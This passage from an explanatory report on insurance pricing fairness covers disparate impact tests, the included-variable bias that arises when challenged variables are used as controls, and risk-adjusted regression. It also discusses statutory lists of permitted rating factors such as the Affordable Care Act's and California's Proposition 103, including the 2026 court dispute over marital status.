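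The adjustment also removes only the influence of the attributes that the insurer includes. Credit scores adjusted for race may still stand in for disability. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes to protect before the method is applied. The Federal Trade Commission treated credit scores as a rating factor and race as the protected attribute, while the Québec study treated the credit score itself as the protected attribute, so the two analyses remove different influences from the price.

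In the engine example, men still pay €96 more than women on average after the adjustment. On this view, the remaining gap is acceptable because a large engine adds €200 to expected claims for either sex. Someone who finds the gap too large could reply that the insurer has shown that engine size predicts claims, but not that it needs to use engine size, since mileage or another factor might predict claims equally well with a smaller effect on men.

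## The view that a variable must be necessary

Some pricing variables burden a protected group, as engine size burdens men. On the necessity view, a regulator should permit such a variable only if it serves a real business need and no practical substitute would meet that need with less harm to the group.

The view comes from US employment law on disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm that a seemingly neutral policy does to a group, regardless of intent.

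### From hiring rules to insurance prices

In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which kept most of its Black employees out of better jobs. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) points out that the company's motive made no difference to the result.

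Courts and agencies later turned this reasoning into a test with shifting burdens of proof. In housing cases it works as follows:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. The claimant can still win by proving that the same interest could be "served by another practice that has a less discriminatory effect", in the wording that the ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports.

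An insurer can justify a variable on the actuarial view by proving that it predicts claims. Under the necessity test, that proof satisfies only the second point, and the insurer may still lose if a different variable would serve the same purpose.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied a similar test to motor insurance in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992). A young single man had complained that Zurich charged him more because of his age, sex and marital status. Ontario's human rights code allowed insurers to make such distinctions on reasonable and bona fide grounds. The majority held that a practice is reasonable if it is a sound and accepted insurance practice and the insurer has no practical alternative. It held that statistical support was not enough, since human rights law exists partly to stop people from being judged by their group's average.

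Zurich nevertheless won. The complaint concerned a premium from 1983, when insurers had no data to base a tariff on other factors. The majority warned the industry not to rely on that excuse indefinitely. Two judges dissented, including Beverley McLachlin, who thought Zurich had not proved it lacked an alternative. The disagreement shows a weakness in the test, because an insurer that never collects data on other factors can always say it has no alternative. Zurich was also using protected attributes directly, so the case for requiring an alternative was stronger than it would be for a variable such as engine size.

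New York's financial regulator has since made the search for alternatives a routine duty. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, adopted in July 2024, covers artificial intelligence and external consumer data, which come from outside the usual insurance sources. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that insurers must show that such data are actuarially valid. Insurers must also assess the data for discrimination, in steps that Consumer Reports (2024) described when commenting on the draft. The insurer checks for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If it finds one, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that reasonably meets its business needs. The final letter kept these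 steps, and insurers must repeat the search at least once a year, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024).

New York therefore requires the insurer to search for an alternative, whereas in a US housing case the claimant has to find one. The difference matters a great deal in insurance because a claimant needs the claims data to show that another variable would predict claims equally well, and the insurer holds those data.

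### How far US federal law supports the view

The main federal route for challenging insurance prices in this way is the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers home insurance but not motor or life insurance. According to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2023), every federal appeals court that considered the question before 2013 accepted disparate impact claims under the Act. HUD put the three-part test into a regulation in 2013. Insurers' associations sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2014 that the Act did not allow such claims. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four, in a case about housing subsidies, that the Act does allow them.

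That decision left open how the test applies to pricing based on risk. Insurers argued that state law already dictates which criteria they may use. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court Rules in Favor of HUD in Disparate Impact Rule Case* (2023) reports that they also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which generally leaves insurance regulation to the states. NAMIC, one of the associations that sued, objected that the rule would turn insurance into "an agent of political policymaking".

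Two district courts rejected the insurers' challenges. In the Illinois case, Judge Pallmeyer (2024) said courts had not resolved the "longstanding and difficult question" of whether home insurers are liable for decisions based on risk. She upheld HUD's refusal to exempt them, according to Bloomberg Law's *HUD Disparate-Impact Rule for Homeowners Insurance Held Valid* (2024). Both cases concerned the regulation itself, so neither judge had to decide whether a particular rating factor was necessary.

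The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, HUD told its staff that September to prioritize intentional discrimination. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. It reasoned that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so its rules carried little weight.

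Neither the order nor HUD's proposal can repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, so homeowners could still sue. Enforcement would become harder without the regulations, however, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*. Some states, including Illinois and California, also have broader disparate impact laws. In September 2026, while the administration was still moving to eliminate the federal standard, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). For now, an insurer is more likely to face the necessity test in a state such as New York than in a case brought by a federal agency.

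### Why a challenged variable cannot serve as a control

Huang and Hooker treat conditional demographic parity as a statistical form of disparate impact. The legal scholar Ian Ayres showed in 2005 how the choice of permitted variables can determine the outcome of a case in advance.

Ayres imagined a regression testing whether Duke Power was less likely to hire Black applicants than white ones. If the regression controlled for having a diploma, the racial gap would probably shrink, because the diploma requirement excluded many Black applicants. But the case was about whether the company could justify that requirement, and anyone who controls for diplomas assumes that it could.

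Likewise, if drivers complain that credit scores raise premiums for their group, comparing drivers with equal scores can show only whether the insurer also disadvantages the group in some other way. In the earlier example with mileage and credit, the auditor may control only for a factor that nobody challenges. The insurer must therefore justify a gap of €30 if the dispute is about credit, €80 if it is about mileage, and the full €110 if it is about both.

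Jung and colleagues, following Ayres, use the term "included-variable bias" for the error of controlling for too much. This error understates discrimination because one of the controls is part of how the discrimination happens. It can even hide intentional discrimination. For example, a study of redlining that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial gap in lending, since lenders used neighbourhood to exclude Black borrowers.

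Omitted-variable bias is the opposite danger. If an auditor leaves out a factor that affects claims and differs between groups, an ordinary difference in risk can look like discrimination.

A modern version of the diploma rule shows both errors. Suppose expected claims are €300 for low-mileage drivers and €500 for high-mileage drivers. The insurer charges each driver the expected claims for their mileage, plus €50 if they have no diploma, although diplomas have no connection with claims. In group A, 20% of drivers have high mileage and 20% lack a diploma. In group B, both figures are 60%. Having a diploma doesn't depend on mileage in either group.

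| Auditor controls for | Gap between group B and group A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €100 |
| Diploma | €80 |
| Mileage and diploma | €0 |
| Expected claims | €20 |

Only the last figure isolates the harm from the pointless surcharge. The share of policyholders who pay it is 40 percentage points higher in group B. An auditor who uses no controls also blames the insurer for €80 that comes from mileage, while controlling for everything in the tariff hides the effect of the surcharge.

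In practice, it is often unclear which error a control would cause. A zip code may stand in for race, but it may also contain information about traffic and theft. Ayres later suggested keeping such controls but capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. In the example, capping the diploma coefficient at zero gives the right answer of €20. An auditor of a real tariff would have to defend a separate cap for every doubtful variable.

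### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues propose to take the caps from the data. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including protected attributes and possible proxies. A variable gets only as much weight as its relationship with the outcome supports.
2. Compare how the decision maker treats members of different groups who have the same estimated risk. Risk is the only control, so a variable that is unrelated to risk cannot explain the gap away.
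3. Calculate how far the result could change if the data lack a factor that affected both the decisions and the outcomes.

They tried the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect a weapon, so the relevant risk is the chance of finding one. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Before any adjustment, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people. A regression that controlled for everything recorded before the frisk cut this ratio to about 1.2, while controlling for risk alone raised it to about 2.

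The gap grew because the white people officers stopped were more likely to carry weapons (2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic people). The regression with every control went wrong because it adjusted for reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but were weak predictors of weapons. The gaps remained when the researchers allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. They also remained after the researchers controlled for location, although the Hispanic ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.6.

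To apply the method to premiums, an auditor would first fit a model of claims and calculate the expected cost μ of each policyholder. The comparison is then a regression of the price π:

π = α + g(μ) + θ × (1 if the person is in group b, otherwise 0)

Here g is a curve that describes how prices rise with risk, and θ is the average extra amount that group b pays at equal risk. In the diploma example, diplomas have no weight in the claims model, and θ is €20. The result is a form of conditional demographic parity in which expected claims is the only permitted variable.

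Insurance data have an advantage over police data because an insurer records claims for everyone it covers, while officers find out whether someone has a weapon only if they search. Suppose night driving raises claims and the insurer charges for it correctly, but the auditor has no data on it. If the claims model includes group membership, the group that drives more at night will have both higher prices and a higher estimated risk, so on average no false gap appears between the two.

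An auditor who lacks data on group membership when fitting the claims model loses this protection. If night driving adds €100 to claims and is 20 percentage points more common in group B among people with the same estimated risk, it would explain the whole of a €20 gap. If other evidence suggests that the difference in night driving is at most 5 points, at least €15 of the gap remains unexplained. A similar problem affects studies of quotes, since nobody knows what claims people would have made if they had bought their insurance elsewhere.

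The method also improves on simply comparing the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims for each group. Suppose an insurer charges everyone their expected claims plus €100 for expenses. On average, it pays out 75% of the premium for a driver with expected claims of €300 and 83% for one with expected claims of €500. The group with more high-risk drivers then seems to get a better deal, even though drivers with equal risk pay the same. This effect could partly explain the higher payout rates that the Federal Trade Commission found for African American customers.

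Risk-adjusted regression covers only part of the necessity test, however. In the earlier example, the €100 surcharge for poor credit matches expected claims exactly, so it creates no price gap between the groups at equal risk. The insurer would pass even if another variable predicted claims equally well and burdened group B less. In this respect, the method is closer to the actuarial view than to the Canadian court's test.

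### Biased claims and protected data

The method relies on accurate claims records. Jung and colleagues intend it for decisions with a clearly measurable objective, such as searches for weapons, where it is easy to record whether one was found. Insurance claims depend more on human judgement. Suppose drivers in two groups cause the same losses, worth €400 a year on average, but adjusters blame group B more often in disputed accidents, which raises its recorded cost to €440. If the insurer charges group B €40 more, the premium matches the recorded risk and the regression shows no problem. The sensitivity analysis in the last step will not reveal the error, because it allows for missing factors but not for errors in the recorded outcome.

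In a court brief supporting HUD's rule, NFHA (2024) argued that insurers' underwriting and pricing are not the product of "purely objective risk-sorting". This is a reason to examine how insurers handle claims before relying on their records, but it doesn't establish the size or even the direction of the distortion. If adjusters underpaid group B instead, its recorded cost would be too low, and fair premiums would look excessive.

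Including protected attributes in the risk estimate causes a different problem. Jung and colleagues include them because omitting them can make the estimates worse. For example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that omits sex overstates their risk. But insurers may not be allowed to charge for such differences. Suppose a woman with low mileage costs €300, men cost €100 more than women, high mileage adds €100 for either sex, and the law bans pricing by sex. A woman with high mileage and a man with low mileage then both cost €400. A lawful tariff might charge €450 for high mileage and €350 for low mileage. The woman would pay €100 more than the man at equal risk, so women would appear disadvantaged under this method entirely because of the ban.

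A tariff that broke the ban would also pass a test that compares prices at equal risk. An insurer that charged men and women exactly what they cost would show no gap at equal risk, and neither would one that priced openly by race in the same way. An auditor therefore needs a separate rule against direct discrimination. To avoid penalizing insurers for obeying that rule, the auditor could average the protected attribute out of the risk estimate, as proponents of the adjustment view recommend.

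Many insurers also do not have data on protected characteristics. New York lets them test with whatever such data they hold or can reasonably infer, according to Alston & Bird's *NYDFS Issues Final Circular Letter Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024). But errors in inferred race bias the estimated price gap, as Huang and Hooker note.

### What counts as necessary

Even with perfect data, people disagree about how much an insurer must prove. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that an employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". It would also require claimants to identify an equally effective alternative. The opinion concerns employment, but if the same standard applied to insurance, almost any variable that predicts claims would count as necessary. New York requires only that the alternative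 reasonably meet the insurer's needs, so it could be somewhat less accurate.

The wording could decide a case. This example uses only the low-mileage drivers from the credit example, with equal numbers in each group. Their expected claims are €300, or €400 for those with poor credit, who make up 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Suppose a device that records harsh braking flags 80% of the drivers with poor credit and 20% of the others, and the flag gives no further information about claims once credit is known. The table compares three tariffs that each cover total claims. The typical error is again the root-mean-square difference between the price and expected claims.

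| Factor used | Gap between groups | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | €30 | €0 |
| Braking flag | €10 | €39 |
| Neither | €0 | €48 |

The braking flag removes two thirds of the gap but loses most of the accuracy that credit provides, so it fails a standard of equal effectiveness. Under New York's wording, whether the flag is an acceptable alternative depends on how much accuracy an insurer reasonably needs, and an insurer that switched to it could lose its best customers to a competitor that kept using credit. Cost also matters because the insurer would have to supply the devices. Jung and colleagues observe that courts have largely left open how far the law requires decision makers to adopt more efficient methods.

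Some opponents argue that the search is itself discriminatory. The America First Policy Institute's *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law* cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard a valid test because of its racial results unless it has a strong basis in evidence for expecting to be liable. An insurer that rejects a pricing model because of its effect on one race may seem to do the same. NFHA's brief replies that insurers can reduce unjustified disparities through race-neutral changes. Replacing credit with a braking flag would be race-neutral in one sense, because the new tariff would apply the same rule to every driver. But the insurer would have chosen the flag after looking at prices by race, and a claims model can't be used to decide whether it may do so to narrow the gap by €20.

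## The view that the list of permitted variables is a political choice

Replacing credit records with the braking flag would narrow the gap between groups but make prices less accurate. An insurer can measure both effects, but measuring them does not determine how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. On the political view, choosing permitted variables always involves a judgement of this kind about who should pay for whose risks, so elected lawmakers, or regulators who answer to them, should make the choice. Frees and Huang (2023), in *The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary*, come close to this position. They argue that actuaries calculate premiums from the available information, but that society chooses which variables to use.

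A good argument for the political view is that competing views leave similar decisions open, such as which causal paths are acceptable or which attributes to protect. Even the actuarial view assumes that people should pay what they are expected to cost, which is a moral principle, not a finding about claims. Supporters of the political view can still use statistical evidence, since a legislature should know how well a variable predicts claims before deciding whether to permit it.

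### Reasons for excluding accurate predictors

People often argue that nobody should pay more because of something they cannot control. In *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws*, Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz contrast speeding tickets, which drivers can avoid, with genes, which nobody chooses.

This argument also has an economic version. Nobody can buy insurance before birth against inheriting a costly disease, but a ban on genetic pricing has an effect similar to that of such insurance. Suppose 1% of an insurer's customers carry a gene that adds €20,000 a year to expected claims. If the insurer cannot use the gene in pricing, non-carriers pay €200 more than their expected claims and carriers pay €19,800 less than theirs. Avraham and colleagues point out that, unlike income tax, such a transfer does not reduce people's incentive to work. However, other policyholders bear the cost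 instead of all taxpayers, which may be unfair if those policyholders are few.

It is often hard to judge how much control people have over a risk factor. Smoking and diet involve choices, but they also reflect addiction, childhood habits and poverty. Nobody controls their age, but Frees and Huang suggest that people may tolerate pricing by age because everyone has the same chance to gain and lose from it over a lifetime.

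Past injustice is another reason to exclude a variable. US courts apply their strictest review to laws that distinguish people by race, religion or national origin, partly because of past discrimination against certain groups and those groups' lack of political power. This constitutional rule does not bind private insurers, but states could apply the same principles to them. This reason can apply even if the disadvantaged group would gain financially. Avraham and colleagues imagine an insurer that offers African Americans better rates on annuities, which pay an income for life, because African Americans die younger on average. People might object because the insurer would seem to accept an unjust difference in life expectancy.

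Insurers can also increase the risks they later measure. Frees and Huang quote the legal scholar Tom Baker, who says of redlining that when insurers avoid a neighbourhood, banks find it riskier to lend there, so investment falls and the neighbourhood declines further.

Privacy can justify excluding a variable whether or not it reflects past injustice. People may want to keep their HIV status, genetic test results or sexual orientation from an insurer, but they cannot easily refuse to answer if they need insurance to drive or own a home. Disclosure can also discourage useful behaviour. Frees and Huang cite evidence that fear of genetic discrimination has led people to avoid recommended tests and refuse to take part in research. Some US laws stop insurers from using a history of domestic abuse, because victims might otherwise not seek medical care or call the police.

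The case for excluding a variable is stronger if people need the insurance to live an ordinary life. Many countries treat health insurance as a social good that everyone should have, while life insurance is more often a voluntary purchase. This may help explain why the US federal ban on pricing by genetic information covers health insurers but not life insurers.

These reasons can conflict. Smokers have some control over their habit, which supports charging them more, but a large surcharge could make health insurance unaffordable for people who are likely to need it. US law compromises between the two concerns.

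### The US list for health insurance

Most rules against insurance discrimination name the factors that insurers may not use and leave the others open. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, instead names the factors that insurers may use and prohibits all others. CMS's *Market Rating Reforms*, a summary by the federal agency for health programmes, gives the four permitted factors for individual and small-group insurance since January 2014:

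- age, with a maximum ratio of 3 to 1 between adults' premiums
- tobacco use, with a maximum ratio of 1.5 to 1
- geographic area
- family size

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair health insurance premiums* (2020), the rate for a particular plan may vary "only by" the listed factors. The list omits sex, so insurers cannot price by it. The Act also prohibits insurers from refusing people because of existing illnesses, which would otherwise be an easy way to avoid high-risk customers.

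For people who buy the same plan, the permitted set is

Xₚ = {age, tobacco use, area, family size}

A lawful tariff satisfies conditional demographic parity for this set, because people who match on all four variables pay the same. But the criterion does not enforce the limits on age and tobacco. An insurer that charged 64-year-olds six times as much as 21-year-olds would still pass a test for sex discrimination if men and women of the same age paid the same. The Act therefore needs separate limits on how much a permitted variable can change the price. Xin and Huang compare such limits to the four-fifths rule in US hiring, which allows differences between groups up to a set ratio.

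Suppose 64-year-olds average $10,000 a year in claims and 21-year-olds average $2,000, with equal numbers of each. Premiums equal to expected claims would have a ratio of 5 to 1. If the law limits the ratio by age to 3 to 1, an insurer that breaks even charges $9,000 and $3,000, so each younger customer contributes $1,000 towards an older customer's claims.

The limits do not necessarily remove proxy effects. In the earlier example of smokers and non-smokers, an insurer that left out sex would charge smokers about 30% more. This surcharge is within the limit for tobacco, but most of it would reflect sex, which insurers are not allowed to use.

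States can choose stricter rules. According to CMS, they can set lower ratios for age or tobacco, or adopt community rating with uniform categories for different types of family. Under community rating, premiums do not depend on individual risk.

### Community rating in Ireland

Boonen and colleagues give Irish private health insurance as an example of community rating. Premiums are uniform within each plan, whatever the customer's health or other risk characteristics. The permitted set within a plan is therefore empty:

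Xₚ = { }

Every plan satisfies even ordinary demographic parity, because all its customers pay the same. But groups can still pay different amounts on average if they have different plans or insurers. Risk equalization transfers money from insurers with low-risk customers to those with high-risk customers. Boonen and colleagues warn that fairness across the market may suffer if it fails.

Suppose two insurers sell identical cover to 1,000 people each. Younger customers cost €500 a year and older ones €2,500. Younger people make up 80% of insurer A's customers but only 40% of insurer B's. The equalization scheme collects €800 from an insurer for each younger customer and pays it €1,200 for each older one. (These figures illustrate the principle and are not the Irish rates.)

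| Average per customer | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | €900 | €1,700 |
| Paid into the scheme | €640 | €320 |
| Received from the scheme | €240 | €720 |
| Final cost | €1,300 | €1,300 |

Without the scheme, one insurer would have to charge €900 and the other €1,700 to break even. Older people would then pay €1,500 on average and younger people €1,167, even though each insurer charges all its customers the same. Insurers would also have a strong reason to avoid older customers. With the scheme, both can charge €1,300.

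The scheme in this example has to use age, although the insurers cannot use it to set premiums. Banning a variable from pricing therefore need not mean banning its collection, and the ban may not work without the data.

### A scale from actuarial pricing to solidarity

Lawmakers can also choose a compromise between charging each group its own expected claims and charging all groups the same. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, describe the possible compromises with a number α between 0 and 1. Among people with the same ordinary rating factors x, the lowest price must be at least α times the highest. For every pair of groups d and d′, this means

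price(x, d) ≥ α × price(x, d′)

If α is 0, the rule imposes no limit, and the insurer can charge each group its expected claims, μ(x, d). If α is 1, everyone with the same x pays the average for the whole class, μ(x). Zhang and colleagues call these the actuarially fair and solidarity-fair premiums. The attribute d can be any variable whose use regulators restrict. The Affordable Care Act's limits correspond to α = 1/3 for age and α = 2/3 for tobacco, and the EU ban on pricing by sex corresponds to α = 1.

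The method chooses the prices with the smallest squared error that satisfy the limit and cover expected claims within each class. In the paper's example, half the customers cost 10 each and half cost 100, so the pooled price is 55. With α = 0.5, the low-risk price must be at least half the high-risk price. If p is each group's share, the best high-risk price is

(α × p_low × 10 + p_high × 100) / (α² × p_low + p_high) = 52.5 / 0.625 = 84

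and the low-risk price is 42. These prices average 63, although claims average only 55. The insurer could meet the same limit and exactly cover its claims by charging about 37 and 73. The method chooses the higher prices because raising both in proportion reduces the squared error for the high-risk group by more than it increases the error for the low-risk group.

This can make the compromise worse for low-risk customers than full pooling. If they make up 90% of the class, the pooled price is 19, but the method charges them about 22 and high-risk customers about 45. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this result. A regulator could avoid it in this case by requiring total premiums to equal total expected claims, which would give prices of about 17 and 35.

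Solidarity in this method applies only among people with the same ordinary rating factors. The premium at α = 1 is the unaware price, so it can still contain proxy effects, such as the extra €60 for a large engine in the first motor example.

The loss of accuracy at a given α depends on the data. In a US health insurance dataset with sex as the restricted attribute, the squared error was 10.41 at α = 0.6 and 10.70 at α = 0.8, but 17.03 at α = 0.99. In one simulated dataset, the error had doubled by α = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the error against α before choosing a value. They also cite research suggesting that the public accepts some cross-subsidy if prices still broadly reflect risk. Lawmakers can use such evidence, but they still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for more equal prices.

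### Whether legislatures choose well

Lawmakers may respond to whichever group complains most effectively instead of weighing the moral reasons. Avraham and colleagues describe insurance regulation as a contest between insurers, consumer groups, regulators and politicians in which insurers often, but not always, get their way. Some bans may be mainly symbolic. Legislators can ban a factor that insurers do not use in order to look active, and insurers may support the ban because it reduces pressure for other restrictions.

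Legislatures can also fail to address cases on which most people agree. In about 2012, more than half of US jurisdictions had no specific ban on using race in life, health or disability insurance. Avraham and colleagues suspected that almost no insurers explicitly used race, so legislators may have seen little need to act.

However, *Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2014), by the same three authors, argues that three factors explain much of the variation between state laws: how well a characteristic predicts claims, how much adverse selection a restriction would cause, and how illicit people consider its use. This suggests that the laws are not arbitrary, but it does not rule out lobbying. Insurers have good reason to oppose a ban that would cause adverse selection, so principled lawmaking and effective lobbying could produce similar laws.

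Lists written into statutes may also become outdated as insurers obtain new data. Prince and Schwarcz argue that as AI improves and datasets grow, proxy discrimination will increasingly undermine laws that restrict the use of particular traits. Frees and Huang describe how the US retailer Target used about 25 pieces of information to predict which customers were pregnant. If a law prohibited insurers from asking about pregnancy but allowed other variables, an insurer could make a similar prediction from shopping data.

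A closed list like the Affordable Care Act's prevents this, because insurers cannot use shopping data unless lawmakers add it. But a closed list excludes new variables that might predict claims better and burden protected groups less. A motor insurance list written before telematics, for example, might have permitted age but not measured driving behaviour. Lawmakers could let a regulator update the list, but the regulator would need clear criteria and public oversight.

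A deeper objection is that a legislature can approve an unjust list. If political approval were enough to make a variable legitimate, pricing by race would have been legitimate wherever the law allowed it. Supporters of the political view can reply that the authority to choose does not make every choice right. Critics can still show that a legislature chose badly by using the arguments about control, past injustice, privacy and need.

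Supporters can add that a published list is easier to challenge than a choice hidden in an insurer's model or an auditor's regression. In November 2012, the US health department proposed its rules for applying the Affordable Care Act's list. It issued the final version, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Health Insurance Market Rules; Rate Review* (2013), the following February. Anyone who objected to the tobacco surcharge could read in the rules that it was allowed and how large it could be.

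Critics also need to know how a list affects prices. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Schwarcz Article on Discrimination in Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz argues that US state regulators suppress data that would help people understand how motor and home insurance practices affect minorities. Without such data, critics cannot measure how much each permitted variable adds to minority customers' premiums.

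## Which variables the law permits in motor, home, life and annuity insurance

The Affordable Care Act's list of permitted variables covers only health insurance. Boonen and colleagues note that the permitted set may vary between types of insurance because the actuarial reasons and regulatory standards vary. The same variable can also measure different things. A postcode indicates traffic and theft risks to a motor insurer, flood and fire risks to a home insurer, and life expectancy to an annuity provider. British companies began to price annuities by postcode in 2007, and customers in areas where people die younger, which are usually poorer, got a larger income for the same money. A ban on postcodes would therefore reduce annuity incomes in those areas, although it might make motor insurance cheaper there.

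Women live longer on average, so insurers that price by sex charge women less for life insurance but pay them less each month from an annuity.

Customers have more choice about whether to buy some kinds of insurance than others. Almost every US state requires drivers to buy liability cover, and mortgage lenders insist on home insurance, but life insurance is usually voluntary. Customers can also change some of the things insurers measure, such as how far they drive or how old their roof is, but they can't change their age or genes.

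Life insurers are the most exposed to customers who know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Someone who has just learned of a fatal illness could apply for a very large life policy, whereas the owner of a $20,000 car cannot usefully insure it for $1 million. Life insurers also usually cannot raise the price later if a customer's health gets worse.

### California's ranked factors

California has one of the strictest lists in motor insurance. Voters approved it in 1988 as Proposition 103, at a time when insurers could set rates without the state's approval. The California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026) sets out the factors that must determine premiums, "in decreasing order of importance":

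1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles driven each year
3. years of driving experience
4. other factors that the state's insurance commissioner adopts by regulation and that have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss"

Insurers must use the first three. Regulations from 1996 add optional factors, including the type of vehicle, academic standing and marital status, and prohibit all others. They specifically prohibit any factor based even partly on race, language, religion, national origin, age or sexual orientation, among other traits. Each insurer files its proposed factors with the commissioner, who checks them against the insurer's past losses.

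The ranking limits how much a factor can affect the premium. As a simplified example, suppose a factor's importance is the average percentage by which it moves premiums up or down. An insurer's data support a 10% discount for low mileage and a 10% surcharge for high mileage, as well as a 15% discount for married drivers and a 15% surcharge for unmarried ones. Each of these groups has the same number of drivers. Marital status would then count for more than mileage, which the ranking does not allow. The insurer must shrink the effect of marital status or enlarge the effect of mileage, and either change makes prices fit its claims data less well.

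A purely predictive standard would not produce this ranking. The causal view explains the first three factors better, since careless driving, long distances and inexperience lead to accidents in obvious ways. But the political view best explains the system as a whole, because voters chose the main factors, an elected commissioner chooses the others, and the legislature needs a two-thirds majority to amend the scheme.

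When the law requires insurers to use driving experience but prohibits age, experience acts as a proxy for age. Suppose expected claims are $500 for an experienced driver over 25, inexperience adds $200, and being under 25 adds $300. If 90% of new drivers and 5% of experienced ones are under 25, an insurer that leaves age out of its tariff charges new drivers $970 and experienced drivers $515. A 45-year-old new driver pays $970, although her expected claims are $700. Proponents of the adjustment view would keep experience in the tariff but average the effect of age over all customers. If new drivers make up a tenth of customers, she would then pay about $740. Hawaii avoids this problem by prohibiting motor insurers from using either age or length of driving experience.

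California's regulators have not always been free to remove pricing factors. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Rules Would Hike Cost for Most Drivers* reports that an early commissioner, Roxani Gillespie, tried to eliminate ZIP codes, age, gender and marital status. In May 1990 a judge threw out her regulations, ruling that motor insurance prices must be based on cost.

A later commissioner, Dave Jones, removed sex from the permitted variables from 1 January 2019. The California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner issues regulations prohibiting gender discrimination in automobile insurance rates* (2019) quotes him saying that the change would base rates on factors "within a driver's control". This reason explains the use of mileage, but the same system requires insurers to use years of driving experience, which drivers cannot accumulate faster.

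### The dispute over marital status

In 2022 Adamma Ison and other unmarried drivers asked a court to order the commissioner to withdraw the rule on marital status. They said the rule cost unmarried people about $56 to $100 more. NBC Palm Springs' *If You're Single, Auto Insurers Can Legally Charge You More* (2026) reports that the difference is usually 5% to 15%, and that insurers cite research showing that unmarried drivers have more collisions and a higher risk of injury.

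The plaintiffs relied on civil rights law and did not dispute that marital status predicts claims. Proposition 103 requires insurers to obey California's civil rights laws, including the Unruh Civil Rights Act. The legislature added marital status to the traits that the Act protects in 2005, and in 2008 it prohibited motor insurers from charging more because of any of those traits.

In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal ruled against them, two to one. The Unruh Act confers no right that is "conditioned or limited by law". The majority held that the 1996 regulation counts as law, is more specific than the Act, and already existed when the legislature added marital status. For the 2008 amendment, the majority relied on a letter in which the bill's author said he did not intend to change the rating factors under Proposition 103.

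Presiding Justice Alison Tucher wrote a 30-page dissent (Rosanes, 2026, *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California*). All three judges agreed that insurers must obey future amendments to the Act, and she reasoned that insurers therefore had to stop using marital status in 2005.

None of the five views explains this outcome. The majority upheld the rule partly because of the order in which California adopted its laws, which is irrelevant to whether marital status is a fair measure of risk. The majority expressly declined to decide whether insurers have a legitimate business interest in pricing by marital status, which would be the first question under the necessity view.

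Ricardo Lara, the commissioner who had defended the regulation in court, proposed two months later to abolish it, so that insurers could no longer use marital status in private motor rates. In Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), he says prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married". Many other states still permit insurers to use marital status, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026).

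Consumer groups object that the surcharge applies to people whose driving has not changed. In the press release *Court Upholds Lara's Endorsement Of Insurer Discrimination*, Consumer Watchdog criticizes the ruling and points to widows, divorcees and single parents. A widow may drive exactly as she did before her husband died, but an insurer that uses marital status can charge her more. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) tested prices at five large insurers and urged the court to prohibit the practice. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, said that marital status "turns Prop 103 upside down", according to a newspaper column that Consumer Watchdog reposted.

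Lara went further than the evidence when he said personal circumstances have "nothing to do" with behaviour behind the wheel. If unmarried drivers have more collisions, marital status has some connection to driving, even if marriage does not cause the difference. Marriage might make people more cautious, or cautious people might be more likely to marry. Marital status may also stand in for age, which California insurers cannot use, because young drivers are more often single. Driving experience accounts for some of that link but probably not all of it.

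On the causal view, marital status is legitimate only if marriage itself makes people safer drivers. On the adjustment view, insurers could keep it but would have to estimate its effect with age in the model and then average over age. Insurers have the claims data to check whether that effect disappears among drivers of the same age, mileage and experience. If it does, even a defender of the actuarial view would have little reason to keep marital status.

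### Credit, education, sex and territory in other states

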